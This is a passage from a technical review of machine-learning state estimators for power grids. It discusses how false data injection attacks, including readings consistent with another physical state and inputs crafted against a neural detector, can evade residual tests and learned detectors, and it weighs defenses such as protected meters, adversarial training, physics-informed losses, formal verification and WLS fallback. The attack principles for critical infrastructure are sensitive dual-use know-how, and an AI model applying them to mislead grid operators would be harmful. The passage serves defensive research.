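To check the learned estimator's output, operators need an up-to-date grid model and more readings than unknowns. If the two-bus grid had only the flow meter, every reading would fit some angle exactly. Operators could then check whether the estimate matched the reading, but not whether the reading was correct.

A load forecast can replace the missing injection meter, but it makes the test much weaker. If the forecast has a typical error of 0.3 p.u. and is exactly right in this case, the flow reading can be wrong by 0.59 p.u. before the test raises an alarm, compared with 0.055 p.u. with a second real meter. The check also misses errors in any part of the state that affects no reading, such as the voltage at the end of an unmetered branch. It is weakest on grids with too few meters and no reliable model, which include many distribution grids and are where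 learned estimators are most attractive.

Sparse metering is a problem in transmission too. Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, tested learned estimators on field data from a US utility whose PMUs directly monitored only about 9% of 1,493 buses. They screened the inputs instead of checking the output, using a statistical test to compare each reading with the range expected from the training data. They replaced outliers with the training average, and the whole process took no more than 33 milliseconds. This substantially reduced the voltage errors at the five buses they show. Moshtagh and colleagues had corrupted 10% to 50% of the PMU inputs in the earlier simulations on the 118-bus system, and the same kind of screening kept the errors low.

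This kind of screening is useful against broken sensors and crude falsification, but it checks each reading separately. If the flow in the two-bus grid normally ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, a false reading of 1.20 passes even when it is inconsistent with the injection meter's reading. The replacement rule could also do harm in an emergency by replacing a genuine extreme reading with an ordinary one. The field test could not measure how often either error happens, because nobody knew the true state at the unmetered buses. The closest substitute was a SCADA snapshot from about the same time.

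### False readings that fit another state

The last row of the table shows a manipulation that no residual test can detect. Readings of 1.20 and −1.20 fit an angle of −0.12 rad perfectly, so both estimators return that angle and both statistics are zero.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains this geometrically. The possible states of a grid produce a set of possible readings, and the WLS statistic measures the distance from the actual readings to that set. An attacker who moves the readings along the set leaves the distance unchanged. The same limit applies to learned detectors that raise an alarm when they reconstruct the readings poorly, because they measure the distance to a learned version of the same set. In Xiao and Weng's simulations, 92% to 97% of nearly consistent false samples passed the chi-square test,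 and 95% to 98% passed a learned residual detector. Larger changes were slightly easier to detect because the samples were not perfectly consistent.

A learned estimator might produce an estimate that does not match consistent false readings if they describe a state unlike any in its training data. The check would then raise an alarm. The same thing would happen if the grid really entered that state, so the alarm would not help the operator tell an attack from an emergency.

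### Protected meters, history and forecasts

Protecting meters is the most direct remedy. In the two-bus grid, securing either meter is enough. In a larger grid, full protection requires enough secured meters to determine the whole state by themselves. For the 118-bus system in the DC approximation, that means at least 117 of the 490 meters. Partial protection also helps. In a test on the 14-bus system, Xiao and Weng found that the share of false samples passing the residual test dropped sharply once the attacker controlled too few meters.

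Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* that researchers have developed methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to add PMUs. They also warn that the standard communication protocol for PMUs lacks necessary security features. A new PMU therefore counts as a protected meter only if the operator also secures its connection.

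Forecasts and earlier states can show that a consistent set of readings is implausible. If the forecast load in the two-bus grid is 1.00 with a typical error of 0.05, a reading of 1.20 is four standard deviations from the forecast and deserves attention. If the typical error is 0.15, the same reading is unremarkable. The load of a single street is much harder to forecast than that of a region, so this evidence is also weaker in distribution grids.

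Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, describe a detector that learns from recent history the directions in which a grid's readings normally vary together, and raises an alarm when they move in other directions. They report that it detected small manipulations that several other learned detectors missed. The method can work only if past readings occupy a narrower range than the power-flow equations allow. A manipulation that satisfies those equations and resembles ordinary load variation would still go undetected, and a genuine but unprecedented change in the grid could cause a false alarm.

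*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) supplements data-driven detection with the physical rule that differences in phase angle around any closed loop in the grid must add up to zero. In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 buses, adding such rules separated attacked readings from normal ones better than purely data-driven detection did. The rules can expose attacks that are only approximately consistent with the grid's physics, but they offer little in most distribution feeders, which operate without closed loops.

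Data from a second communication channel can provide stronger evidence of manipulation, as long as the attacker does not control both channels. Billing data from smart meters, for example, may arrive too late for voltage control but could still reveal that someone had falsified substation readings for weeks.

### Detectors trained on simulated attacks

Many researchers train a neural network to classify each set of readings as normal or attacked. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, note that security restrictions keep real attack data from the public, so they simulated their own. They applied New York load data from July 2021 to the 118-bus and 300-bus systems and altered the power readings in groups of neighboring buses. They trained the detectors on two kinds of attack and tested them on four, including one that replayed readings from four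 minutes earlier.

Their own design combines two kinds of graph filter and weights each one according to the current readings. The table compares it with four of the other designs they tested.

| Detector | Attacks detected, 118 buses | False alarms, 118 buses | Attacks detected, 300 buses | False alarms, 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 40.4% | 21.15% | 25.1% | 18.66% |
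| Recurrent network | 75.4% | 1.98% | 74.7% | 0.56% |
| Graph network, Chebyshev filter | 71.8% | 0.03% | 71.3% | 0.14% |
| Graph network with attention | 74.2% | 0.10% | 73.3% | 0.21% |
| Combined design | 88.6% | 0.10% | 85.2% | 0.14% |

The low false-alarm rates come from only 2,880 normal samples, the equivalent of two days at one sample a minute. A rate of 0.10% means three false alarms, and 0.03% means one, so the difference between those two designs could easily be chance. All the samples also come from the same month, and a detector built using only July data might raise many more false alarms in January.

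The detection rates are also hard to interpret because they pool all four kinds of attack. Missing a replay may do no harm, since load changes little in four minutes, but missing a large consistent change could.

Detectors trained on one kind of attack can fail completely on another. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports a 14-bus test of five detectors. After training on classical false data injection, four of them identified it almost perfectly but caught none of the false readings that a neural network generated.

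An attacker can also craft readings to mislead the detector. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 simulated samples from the 118-bus system, half of which contained false data. It caught 98.6% of ordinary attacks. When the attacker knew the grid and the detector's weights, the detector caught between 0.9% and 18.9% of attacks.

Their defense, published in 2021, was to insert zeros at random before and after the list of readings, which shifts the readings to different input positions each time. An attacker can't know the position in advance, so a change crafted for one position may fail at another. In the ideal case, where changes never work at a second position, k extra inputs give a detection rate of

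1 − 1/(k + 1)

or 50% with one extra input and 90% with nine. Measured detection rates did not follow this formula closely, because some crafted changes worked at several positions, but they rose markedly. The cost was a fall in ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to about 96%. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could prepare for many positions at once, and that no known defense stops every attack of this kind.

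A successor, *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026), replaces the zeros with realistic random values. It detected 92% to 96% of crafted attacks on four test grids, about the same as plain zeros (93% to 95%). The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the padding, so it is unclear whether the newer method is safer.

### Readings with too little noise

In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (October 2026), Liu, Wu and Liu found that false readings generated by neural networks tend to contain too little noise, which is a weakness in such attacks. A network that learns to reproduce past readings by minimizing squared error moves toward the average reading for each operating condition. Meter noise is unpredictable, so the average leaves most of it out. The false readings then agree with one another better than real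 ones do, and the residual statistic is unusually low.

The standard test raises an alarm only when its statistic exceeds an upper limit. Liu, Wu and Liu kept the same statistic but added a lower limit. They set both limits from 1,200 normal samples, so that 2.5% of those samples fell below the range and 2.5% above it. Setting the limits this way requires no examples of attacks. They tested three published attack methods on simulated AC grids with 1% meter noise.

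| Grid | Median statistic, normal | Median statistic, attacked | Attacks detected, standard test | Attacks detected, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 40.2 | 1.9 to 10.0 | 1% to 5% | 89% to 93% |
| 118 buses | 354.7 | 8.0 to 16.0 | 2% to 5% | 99% |

The two-sided test raised false alarms on about 4% of normal samples, roughly the same as the standard test. It offers a large gain for very little effort, since operators who run WLS already calculate the statistic. The attacks also distorted the estimates. In the follow-up study of changing grid layouts, Liu, Wu and Liu found that false readings from one such attack shifted the estimated flow on the most affected line by a median of 16%.

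That study also found that the method still works after switching changes the grid's layout. A small classifier trained on the statistic for one layout of the 14-bus grid kept an F1 score of 0.99 on three others. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The score of a detector trained on the raw readings fell from 0.75 to zero. However, the operator must run the state estimation with the new layout, so an unrecorded switching operation could still cause problems.

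The low statistic stands out only when there are many surplus readings. The 14-bus grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom and a normal range of about 25 to 60. The two-bus grid had only one degree of freedom, so values near zero are common by chance. The limits also have to match the meters' actual accuracy. If a utility replaced its meters with ones twice as accurate but did not update the assumed errors, the typical statistic in the 14-bus grid would fall from about 41 to 10, and genuine readings would look like an attack.

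Results were weaker when the noise was not Gaussian. For one of the attacks on the 14-bus grid, Liu, Wu and Liu found that detection fell from nearly 100% to between 70% and 88%, with the lowest figure for errors correlated between meters. They did not test attackers who adapt to the method. The test also does not protect against classical false data injection, which adds a consistent change to the real readings and so keeps their noise.

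### The burden of false alarms

An operator who estimates the grid's state once a minute makes 1,440 estimates a day. A false-alarm rate of 1%, which would look good in most papers, would therefore produce about 14 false alarms a day. The same rate would produce about 173 a day with estimates every five seconds, and about one a day with estimates every fifteen minutes.

| Detector or test | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day, at one estimate a minute |
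|---|---|---|
| Abdulin and Narimani's combined design, 118 buses | 0.10% | 1 to 2 |
| Random padding, as implied by its reported accuracy | about 3% | 43 |
| Two-sided noise test | about 4% | 58 |
| Standard residual test, correlated meter noise | 22% | 317 |

Real attacks are rare, so even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a grid suffers one hour-long attack a year, and a detector that checks one sample a minute catches 88.6% of attacked samples. It would raise about 53 correct alarms a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also raise about 526 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. In Abdulin and Narimani's test on the 118-bus system, over 99% of the alarms were correct, but half of the test samples contained attacks.

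Requiring several alarms in a row does not filter out false alarms that persist. A stuck meter or an outdated grid model can cause an alarm every minute until someone corrects it. The requirement would help more if false alarms were independent, because at a rate of 1% per one-minute check, three in a row would occur by chance about once in two years. Missed attacks can also persist, because a detector that misses a false state once will probably miss it again a minute later.

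## Which training and design choices make a learned estimator harder to mislead?

Careful training can stop a learned estimator from turning a small disagreement between meters into a large error, but it can't make the estimator reject false readings that fit another possible state. An estimator that hardly responds to its readings also resists most attacks, so a low error under attack is not enough to show that a defense works. Adding realistic noise to the training readings is the defense that takes the least effort, and it is enough to rule out the fragile weights in the two-bus grid. Adversarial training, physics-based designs and formal verification may protect more, but they take more effort.

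### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the error on the readings in the training set. Adversarial training lowers the largest error that an attacker could cause by changing those readings within a budget:

minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ maxₐ ‖f(zᵢ + a; w) − xᵢ‖², with |aⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for each meter j

For each batch of examples, the training program holds the weights fixed and takes several gradient steps that alter the readings to raise the error, reducing any change that exceeds its limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered readings, keeping the original labels. Each gradient step on the readings takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so using ten per batch makes training take about eleven times as long.

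In the two-bus grid, the worst error under attack is twenty times larger for the fragile weights than for the balanced ones. Adversarial training therefore rules out the fragile weights even if the training readings contain no noise. However, it does not favor the balanced weights (−0.05, 0.05) over the weights (−0.1, 0), which ignore the injection meter, because the worst error depends only on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 for both. Training with noise does favor the balanced weights, so a developer has reason to use both methods.

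The budget for each meter should scale with the standard deviation of its error, for example εⱼ = κσⱼ with κ equal to 2 or 3. Suppose the operator adds a PMU that measures the angle at bus 2 with a typical error of 0.0005 rad, about a quarter of the error from the flow meter alone (0.002 rad). If both devices had the same budget of 0.02, an attacker could move a PMU-based estimate by 0.02 rad but a flow-based one by only 0.002 rad, so training would teach the network to ignore the PMU even though it is more accurate. With budgets of two standard deviations, the shifts are 0.001 rad for the PMU and 0.004 rad for the flow meter, and the network learns to rely on the PMU.

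A very large budget creates a different problem. A consistent change of 0.2 p.u. in both readings corresponds to a real angle change of 0.02 rad, but adversarial training keeps the old label, so the network learns to ignore a 20% change in load.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) notes that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data. The earlier example of an unmetered bus shows why. Its voltage differs by 0.04 p.u. between two states whose readings differ by only 0.001. An attacker with a budget of 0.001 can therefore turn one set of readings into the other. An estimator that gets both states right on clean data is then wrong by 0.04 p.u. under attack, while one that always returns the midpoint of the two voltages is wrong by 0.02 p.u. with or without an attack. Adversarial training favors the midpoint because its error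 under attack is smaller. Adding another meter could remove this conflict, but adding more training examples would not.

*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same conflict for the Kalman filter, a classical method that tracks a changing state by combining a prediction with each new measurement. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the filter's error under attack and links the filter's robustness to how strongly the measurements reflect the underlying state. These bounds do not apply directly to a neural network, because a Kalman filter uses known equations for the system.

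The figures on the drawbacks of adversarial training come from an attack detector, not a state estimator. When Li and colleagues trained their detector adversarially, training took about 650 seconds instead of 10, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Part of the extra time went into keeping the altered readings consistent. Adversarial training raised the share of crafted attacks that the detector caught from 4–13% to 62–69% when the attacker controlled 90 meters, but only from 1–4% to 6–15% when the attacker controlled 75.

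Li and colleagues consider the method impractical for large systems. Eleven minutes is not much for a model that an operator trains once, but training time matters more if the grid's layout changes often. If the method lengthened fine-tuning by the same ratio, the fine-tuning that took Elsherif and colleagues under a minute after each switching operation would take 30 to 50 minutes.

### Turning solver steps into layers

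Another approach builds the structure of the WLS solver into the network. With equal meter weights, the usual algorithm, called Gauss-Newton, moves from one guess xᵢ to the next by

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(z − h(xᵢ))

where J contains the slopes of h at xᵢ. Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Data-driven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness*, added a term that keeps the state close to what a trained network D considers typical:

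‖z − h(x)‖² + λ‖x − D(x)‖²

Each solver step then takes the form

xᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢz + BᵢD(xᵢ) + bᵢ

An ordinary solver would calculate Aᵢ, Bᵢ and bᵢ from J and λ at every step. Yang and colleagues instead wrote six steps as successive layers of one large network, a technique called *unrolling*, and learned Aᵢ, Bᵢ, bᵢ and D from examples. The finished network needs no matrix inversions. The readings enter again at every layer, so later layers can correct earlier ones. However, the physics determines only how the layers connect, and nothing forces the learned matrices to match the grid's equations.

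In the two-bus grid under the DC approximation, λ = 50 gives an estimate that weights the WLS angle at 80% and the typical angle at 20%. As long as D returns the same typical angle, a false data injection that moves the WLS angle by 0.02 rad moves this estimate by only 0.016 rad. A real load increase that moves the WLS angle by 0.02 rad also moves the estimate by only 0.016 rad.

Yang and colleagues also trained their network against altered readings. To generate these, they took a single gradient step on the attacker's objective, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the change, instead of setting a fixed limit on the change. They tested the network on the 118-bus system with 800 training samples and 200 test samples, based on load data from a 2012 forecasting competition. Their graphs for a few buses and times show that, under attack, its estimates stayed closer to the true voltages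 than those of three other networks, but they don't give average errors.

This early result is now mainly of historical interest. The test attack used the same single gradient step as the training, so the result showed only that the network could resist an attack it had been trained on. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training helped against single-step attacks but did poorly against attacks with repeated steps. The three competing networks also appear to have had only ordinary training. If so, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the design and how much from the adversarial training.

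### Putting the grid's equations into the loss

A *physics-informed neural network* can have an ordinary design, because the physics enters through its training:

L = λ_d L_data + λ_p L_physics

L_data is the standard squared difference between the estimates and their labels. L_physics usually substitutes the estimated state into the power-flow equations and penalizes any mismatch. This penalty, and the grid model it requires, are used only during training, so the trained network's estimates can still violate the equations on new readings.

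A physics loss reduces fragility only if the training readings contain noise and the loss uses those readings. In the two-bus grid, the fragile estimator returns the correct angle for every consistent pair of readings, so its physics loss on noise-free training data is zero. On noisy readings, its angle implies a flow far from the metered one, and a loss that compares the two flows would penalize it heavily. Such a loss is essentially the WLS objective, so it pushes the network toward the WLS answer.

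In 2025, Falas and colleagues used a different physics term. They calculated the current injected at each bus from the estimated voltages and again from the true voltages in the label, and penalized the difference. Both calculations multiply voltages by the admittance matrix, so the term is a reweighted voltage error. In the two-bus grid, the current error is zero if both voltage estimates are 0.01 p.u. too high, but 0.2 p.u. if one is 0.01 p.u. too high and the other 0.01 p.u. too low. The term therefore emphasizes voltage differences between neighboring buses, which determine line flows. This is useful, but it doesn't check the estimate against the readings.

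A third term rewarded the network for matching known constants, such as voltages that generators hold fixed. Falas and colleagues tried 66 combinations of weights for the three terms and trained the network ten times with each. At about 40 seconds a run, the search takes around seven hours on one graphics card. Most of the best combinations gave the data term only 10% to 20% of the total weight.

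| Grid | Training data | Test data | Reduction in average error against an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Daily load profile | Held-out part of the same data | 57% |
| 14 buses | Generator shutdown | Load 9% higher | 24% |
| 14 buses | Generator shutdown | Load 18% higher | 8% |
| 14 buses | Rise in generation | Load 9% lower | 65% |
| 14 buses | Rise in generation | Load 18% lower | 33% |
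| 14 buses | Short circuit at one bus | Short circuits at three other buses | 21% |
| 118 buses | Daily load profile | Held-out part of the same data | 83% |
| 118 buses | Generator shutdown | Load 314 MW higher | 28% |

The physics-informed network was more accurate in every case, but doubling the load change cut its advantage by half or more. The search also favored it, because the best physics-informed network was selected by test error from hundreds of runs, while the ordinary network was one of the 66 combinations and had ten runs. On the 14-bus grid, this can't explain the whole gain in normal operation, because almost every combination that included the data term beat the ordinary network.

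In the manipulation test described earlier, where the physics-informed network's error was up to 93% lower, every network received the same false readings. Those readings are therefore more like the errors of a badly calibrated meter than an attack designed to exploit a network's weak points.

### Learning how much weight the physics deserves

The balance between data and physics is hard to set in advance, because the two losses differ in scale and shrink at different rates. In 2026, Falas and colleagues let the training process adjust it. Besides the voltages and angles, their network returns cleaned-up values of the power injections that it takes as inputs. It has four losses, for active power, reactive power, voltage and angle. Each loss Lₘ has its own adjustable number sₘ, and training minimizes

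Σₘ (½ e^(−2sₘ) Lₘ + sₘ)

For a given loss Lₘ, the best value of sₘ makes its weight e^(−2sₘ) equal to 1/Lₘ. A loss therefore gains weight as it shrinks, so training does not neglect it. An extra penalty applies when the total weight on the physics terms falls below the total weight on the data terms. In practice, the physics terms dominated for about the first 20 passes through the training data, then their weight settled at about 0.38 times that of the data terms.

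The two power terms in the training loss compare the cleaned-up injections with the injections implied by the estimated voltages. The same network outputs both the cleaned-up injections and the voltages, and the cleaned-up injections have no labels to constrain them. So in principle, the network could satisfy the equations perfectly with a wrong state and matching wrong injections.

Falas and colleagues trained on the 14,822 clean snapshots of the 118-bus system. They then tested on about 3,700 attacked snapshots for each combination of the two attacks and three zones, which had 10, 12 and 16 buses. Both attacks had to keep voltages in the false state between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., nearly preserve the zone's total power, and leave residuals below 95% of the largest seen in normal operation. The stricter attack also had to keep each bus's residual within 5% or 0.001 of its original value, whichever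 was larger.

They compared the learned weights with two sets of fixed weights. A separate search chose the first set before training. For the second, they took the final values of the learned weights and kept them fixed during a new training run. The table gives the average error over all voltages and angles, averaged over the three zones.

| Loss weights | Basic attack | Stricter attack | Both attacks |
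|---|---|---|---|
| Learned during training | 0.0040 | 0.0068 | 0.0054 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.0064 | 0.0176 | 0.0120 |
| Frozen at the learned final values | 0.0117 | 0.0264 | 0.0191 |

The learned weights cut the average error by 55% compared with fixed weights and by 72% compared with frozen ones. They gave the lowest error in all six combinations, with reductions of 17% to 76% compared with fixed weights. The 99th-percentile error also fell, by 52% for voltages and 43% for angles.

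The 72% figure depends heavily on one case, the stricter attack in the 10-bus zone, where the frozen version had an average error of 0.052. Without that case, the reduction is 54%. Falas and colleagues describe the frozen version's training as erratic and do not report how much results vary between training runs. The comparison with fixed weights is steadier and is better evidence that adjusting the balance during training helps.

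### Robust or merely unresponsive?

The attacks in this experiment targeted the grid model and its residual limits, not the network. The 55% reduction is therefore evidence of better performance against one family of false states. It is little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who knows it and looks for the input changes that affect its output most.

The altered injections also describe another valid state, or very nearly do, so a network can score well by giving its readings little weight, but this makes it less accurate when the load has really changed. In the two-bus grid, readings of 1.20 and −1.20 could come from an attack while the true angle is −0.10 rad, or from a real load that puts the angle at −0.12 rad. The estimator returns the same angle in both cases. An estimate of −0.105 rad is off by 0.005 rad in the first case and 0.015 rad in the second. For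 any estimate, the two errors add up to at least 0.02 rad, the distance between the states.

An estimate that lies between the true and false states can move closer to one only by moving away from the other. Still, some of the improvement from learned weights could be genuine. If the fixed-weight network returned states far from both the true and false states, learned weights could have removed those erratic errors without making the network less responsive.

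An experiment could distinguish a robust network from a merely insensitive one by measuring each estimate's distance from the true state and from the false state. Falas and colleagues already calculate both states when they construct an attack, so this measurement needs no new simulations. The experiment would then test the network on real load changes of the same size in the same zones, with correct new labels. Both kinds of network would have lower errors under attack, but on real changes an insensitive network would have higher errors, while a robust one would have equal or lower errors. The experiment should also repeat the comparison with an attack that uses the network's own gradient and makes the readings inconsistent, because an estimator can reject that kind of change without ignoring real events.

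### Proving a limit on the error

*Formal verification* calculates a limit on an estimator's error that holds for every possible change to its inputs within a budget. Testing individual attacks cannot establish such a limit, because an untested attack might cause a larger error. Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, applied formal verification to an estimator that infers the state of a distribution grid from a few PMUs.

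Their networks use rectified linear units, neurons that return their input u if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a solver knows which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a linear function. The method gives each neuron a variable r that must be 0 or 1, and describes its output v with four conditions:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ u − u_min(1 − r), v ≤ u_max·r

Here u_min and u_max are limits on the neuron's input. The conditions force v = u when r = 1 and v = 0 when r = 0. An optimization program searches for the largest and smallest estimate of each voltage over all readings within the budget. It rules out groups of activation patterns at a time, but in the worst case the computation doubles with each added neuron.

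Azimian and colleagues analyzed a network with two layers of 30 neurons on a 34-node test feeder with three PMUs. Even a network this small allows about 10¹⁸ activation patterns. They limited input changes to the assumed meter error, 0.05% in magnitude and 0.025 degrees in angle. Within that limit, the worst possible error at every node was larger than the largest error on the test data. The smallest input change that could cause a 1% voltage error was 0.82% at the most sensitive node, about 16 times the meter error.

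They then applied the method to a real feeder with 642 nodes on one phase and a single PMU at its start. At 115 nodes, the PMU measurements had to change by at least 5.4% to cause a 0.2% voltage error. At the other 527, they found no change that could cause an error that large. This is reassuring about attacks, but it also suggests that the estimates at those nodes hardly respond to the PMU. A network that always returned the same voltage would also pass this test, provided the true voltage seldom changed.

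The guarantee applies only near the operating conditions tested, so it does not cover unusual states absent from the data. Azimian and colleagues may have weakened it further when, to save time, they fixed neurons that were always active or always inactive during training. This excludes any altered readings that would switch such a neuron, which is safe only if the limits on the neuron's input show that no allowed change to the readings could switch it.

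Network size is the main obstacle to verification. Azimian and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. This let a much smaller network reach accuracy similar to that of a network with eight layers of 500 neurons each. Moshtagh and colleagues' estimators for a real transmission system have four layers of 1,500 or 2,000 neurons, at least 100 times as many as the verified network for the test feeder.

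Other methods avoid an exact search by tracking a set of possible values through the network, layer by layer. They lose precision because they may not track how values depend on each other. For example, if a network subtracts a reading between 0.98 and 1.02 from itself, the result is always zero, but treating the two copies as unrelated gives a range from −0.04 to 0.04. A verifier using such a range may be unable to decide whether a network is safe.

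In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) applied a more precise version of this idea to graph neural networks that calculate voltages from power injections on a 24-bus system. They checked ten grid instances for each of three designs and call the work a feasibility demonstration. Their tool does not yet support attention layers, which some recent graph-based estimators use. For networks too large to verify exactly, it offers a statistical guarantee. With 9,230 samples, there is 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs from a given distribution produce outputs within a calculated range. This guarantee is useful for ordinary noise, but an attacker would look for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

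*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which concerns keeping generators synchronized after a fault, describes a simpler check. It samples many random changes and finds the largest region in which none of the sampled changes alters the network's answer. This check is weaker than a proof because, when there are many readings, random samples rarely include the worst combination of positive and negative changes.

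### Falling back to weighted least squares

An operator with enough meters can also limit the damage with a check outside the learned estimator, by running WLS on the same readings and comparing the two estimates. If they differ by no more than a set limit, the operator uses the learned estimate. If they differ by more, the operator uses the WLS estimate, provided it passes its residual test. If it fails, the operator can keep the last accepted estimate for a short time and investigate.

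In the earlier two-bus example, WLS gave −0.10 rad and the fragile estimator gave −0.06 rad. An operator who allowed a difference of at most 0.005 rad between them would switch to WLS and avoid the error. With a limit of d, the error of the estimate in use is at most the WLS error plus d, even against an attacker who knows the network perfectly. The comparison offers no protection when consistent false readings lead both methods to the same wrong state.

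A single WLS run took about 0.04 seconds in Oberließen's test, so computing time is a minor concern. It is harder to decide which estimate to trust when WLS and the learned estimator disagree. On a distribution grid with few meters, WLS depends on load forecasts, and a poor forecast could make the operator abandon the better estimate. An attacker might even cause a disagreement to force the switch. Frequent switching could also make a voltage controller react to the difference between the two methods, so the operator would need a rule against switching back too quickly.

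In the transmission system that Moshtagh and colleagues studied, PMUs cover too few buses for WLS to work from their data alone. A WLS estimate from SCADA data could serve as a slower check, but with 30 PMU samples a second and one SCADA scan every five seconds, the learned estimator would produce 150 estimates between checks. None of the studies discussed here tests such a fallback, so its false-switching rate and its effect on control are unknown.

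### What a credible robustness test needs

In a useful test, the attacker targets the whole system that the operator would rely on and knows exactly how it works. If the system includes a residual test and a fallback, the attacker should try to maximize the error that remains in the estimate after both. Published tests differ widely in how closely they match this.

| Study | What the attack was designed to mislead | Limit on the changes |
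|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The tested network, with one gradient step | A penalty on size, not tied to meter error |
| Azimian and colleagues | The tested network, with an optimization search | The assumed meter error |
| Falas and colleagues, 2025 | No particular estimator | 10% to 30% of the power readings at one bus |
| Falas and colleagues, 2026 | The grid model | 75% of the power injections in a zone |

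Researchers can check whether an attack is strong enough by giving it more steps, more starting points and a larger budget. If any of these changes reduces the damage, the search is failing and the measured robustness is too high. Researchers also need several training runs and a comparison with WLS, as in the overfitting experiment proposed earlier.

A test report should state the attack budget as a multiple of each meter's error, and whether the altered readings remain physically possible. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes an attack that raised a neural estimator's error more than 100-fold, but notes that some of the increase may come from readings that no real grid could produce. Such a result still matters if the operator has no residual test, which might otherwise stop the attack before it did any harm.

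The test data should include layouts and periods absent from training, because a defense may work only under familiar conditions. None of the four studies in the table reports a test on a new switching layout. Field results can also mislead if the training and test data are poorly separated. The estimator that Moshtagh and colleagues trained on both voltage and current readings had an average angle error of 0.041 degrees on simulated test data and 0.851 degrees on field data. The field error fell to 0.177 degrees when they trained it on loads that varied by only 5% around one SCADA snapshot. But the same snapshot supplied the reference values for the test, so a network that always returned its training average could also have scored well.

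Finally, the test should measure how the estimates affect the operator's decisions by counting missed violations, false alarms and unnecessary control actions. A defense that pulls estimates toward typical values can lower the average error and still hide violations. Suppose a customer's voltage falls to 0.94 p.u. when the typical value is 1.00 p.u. If the estimator reports only 80% of the deviation, it returns 0.952 p.u., which is inside a ±5% band, so the controller does not correct the low voltage.
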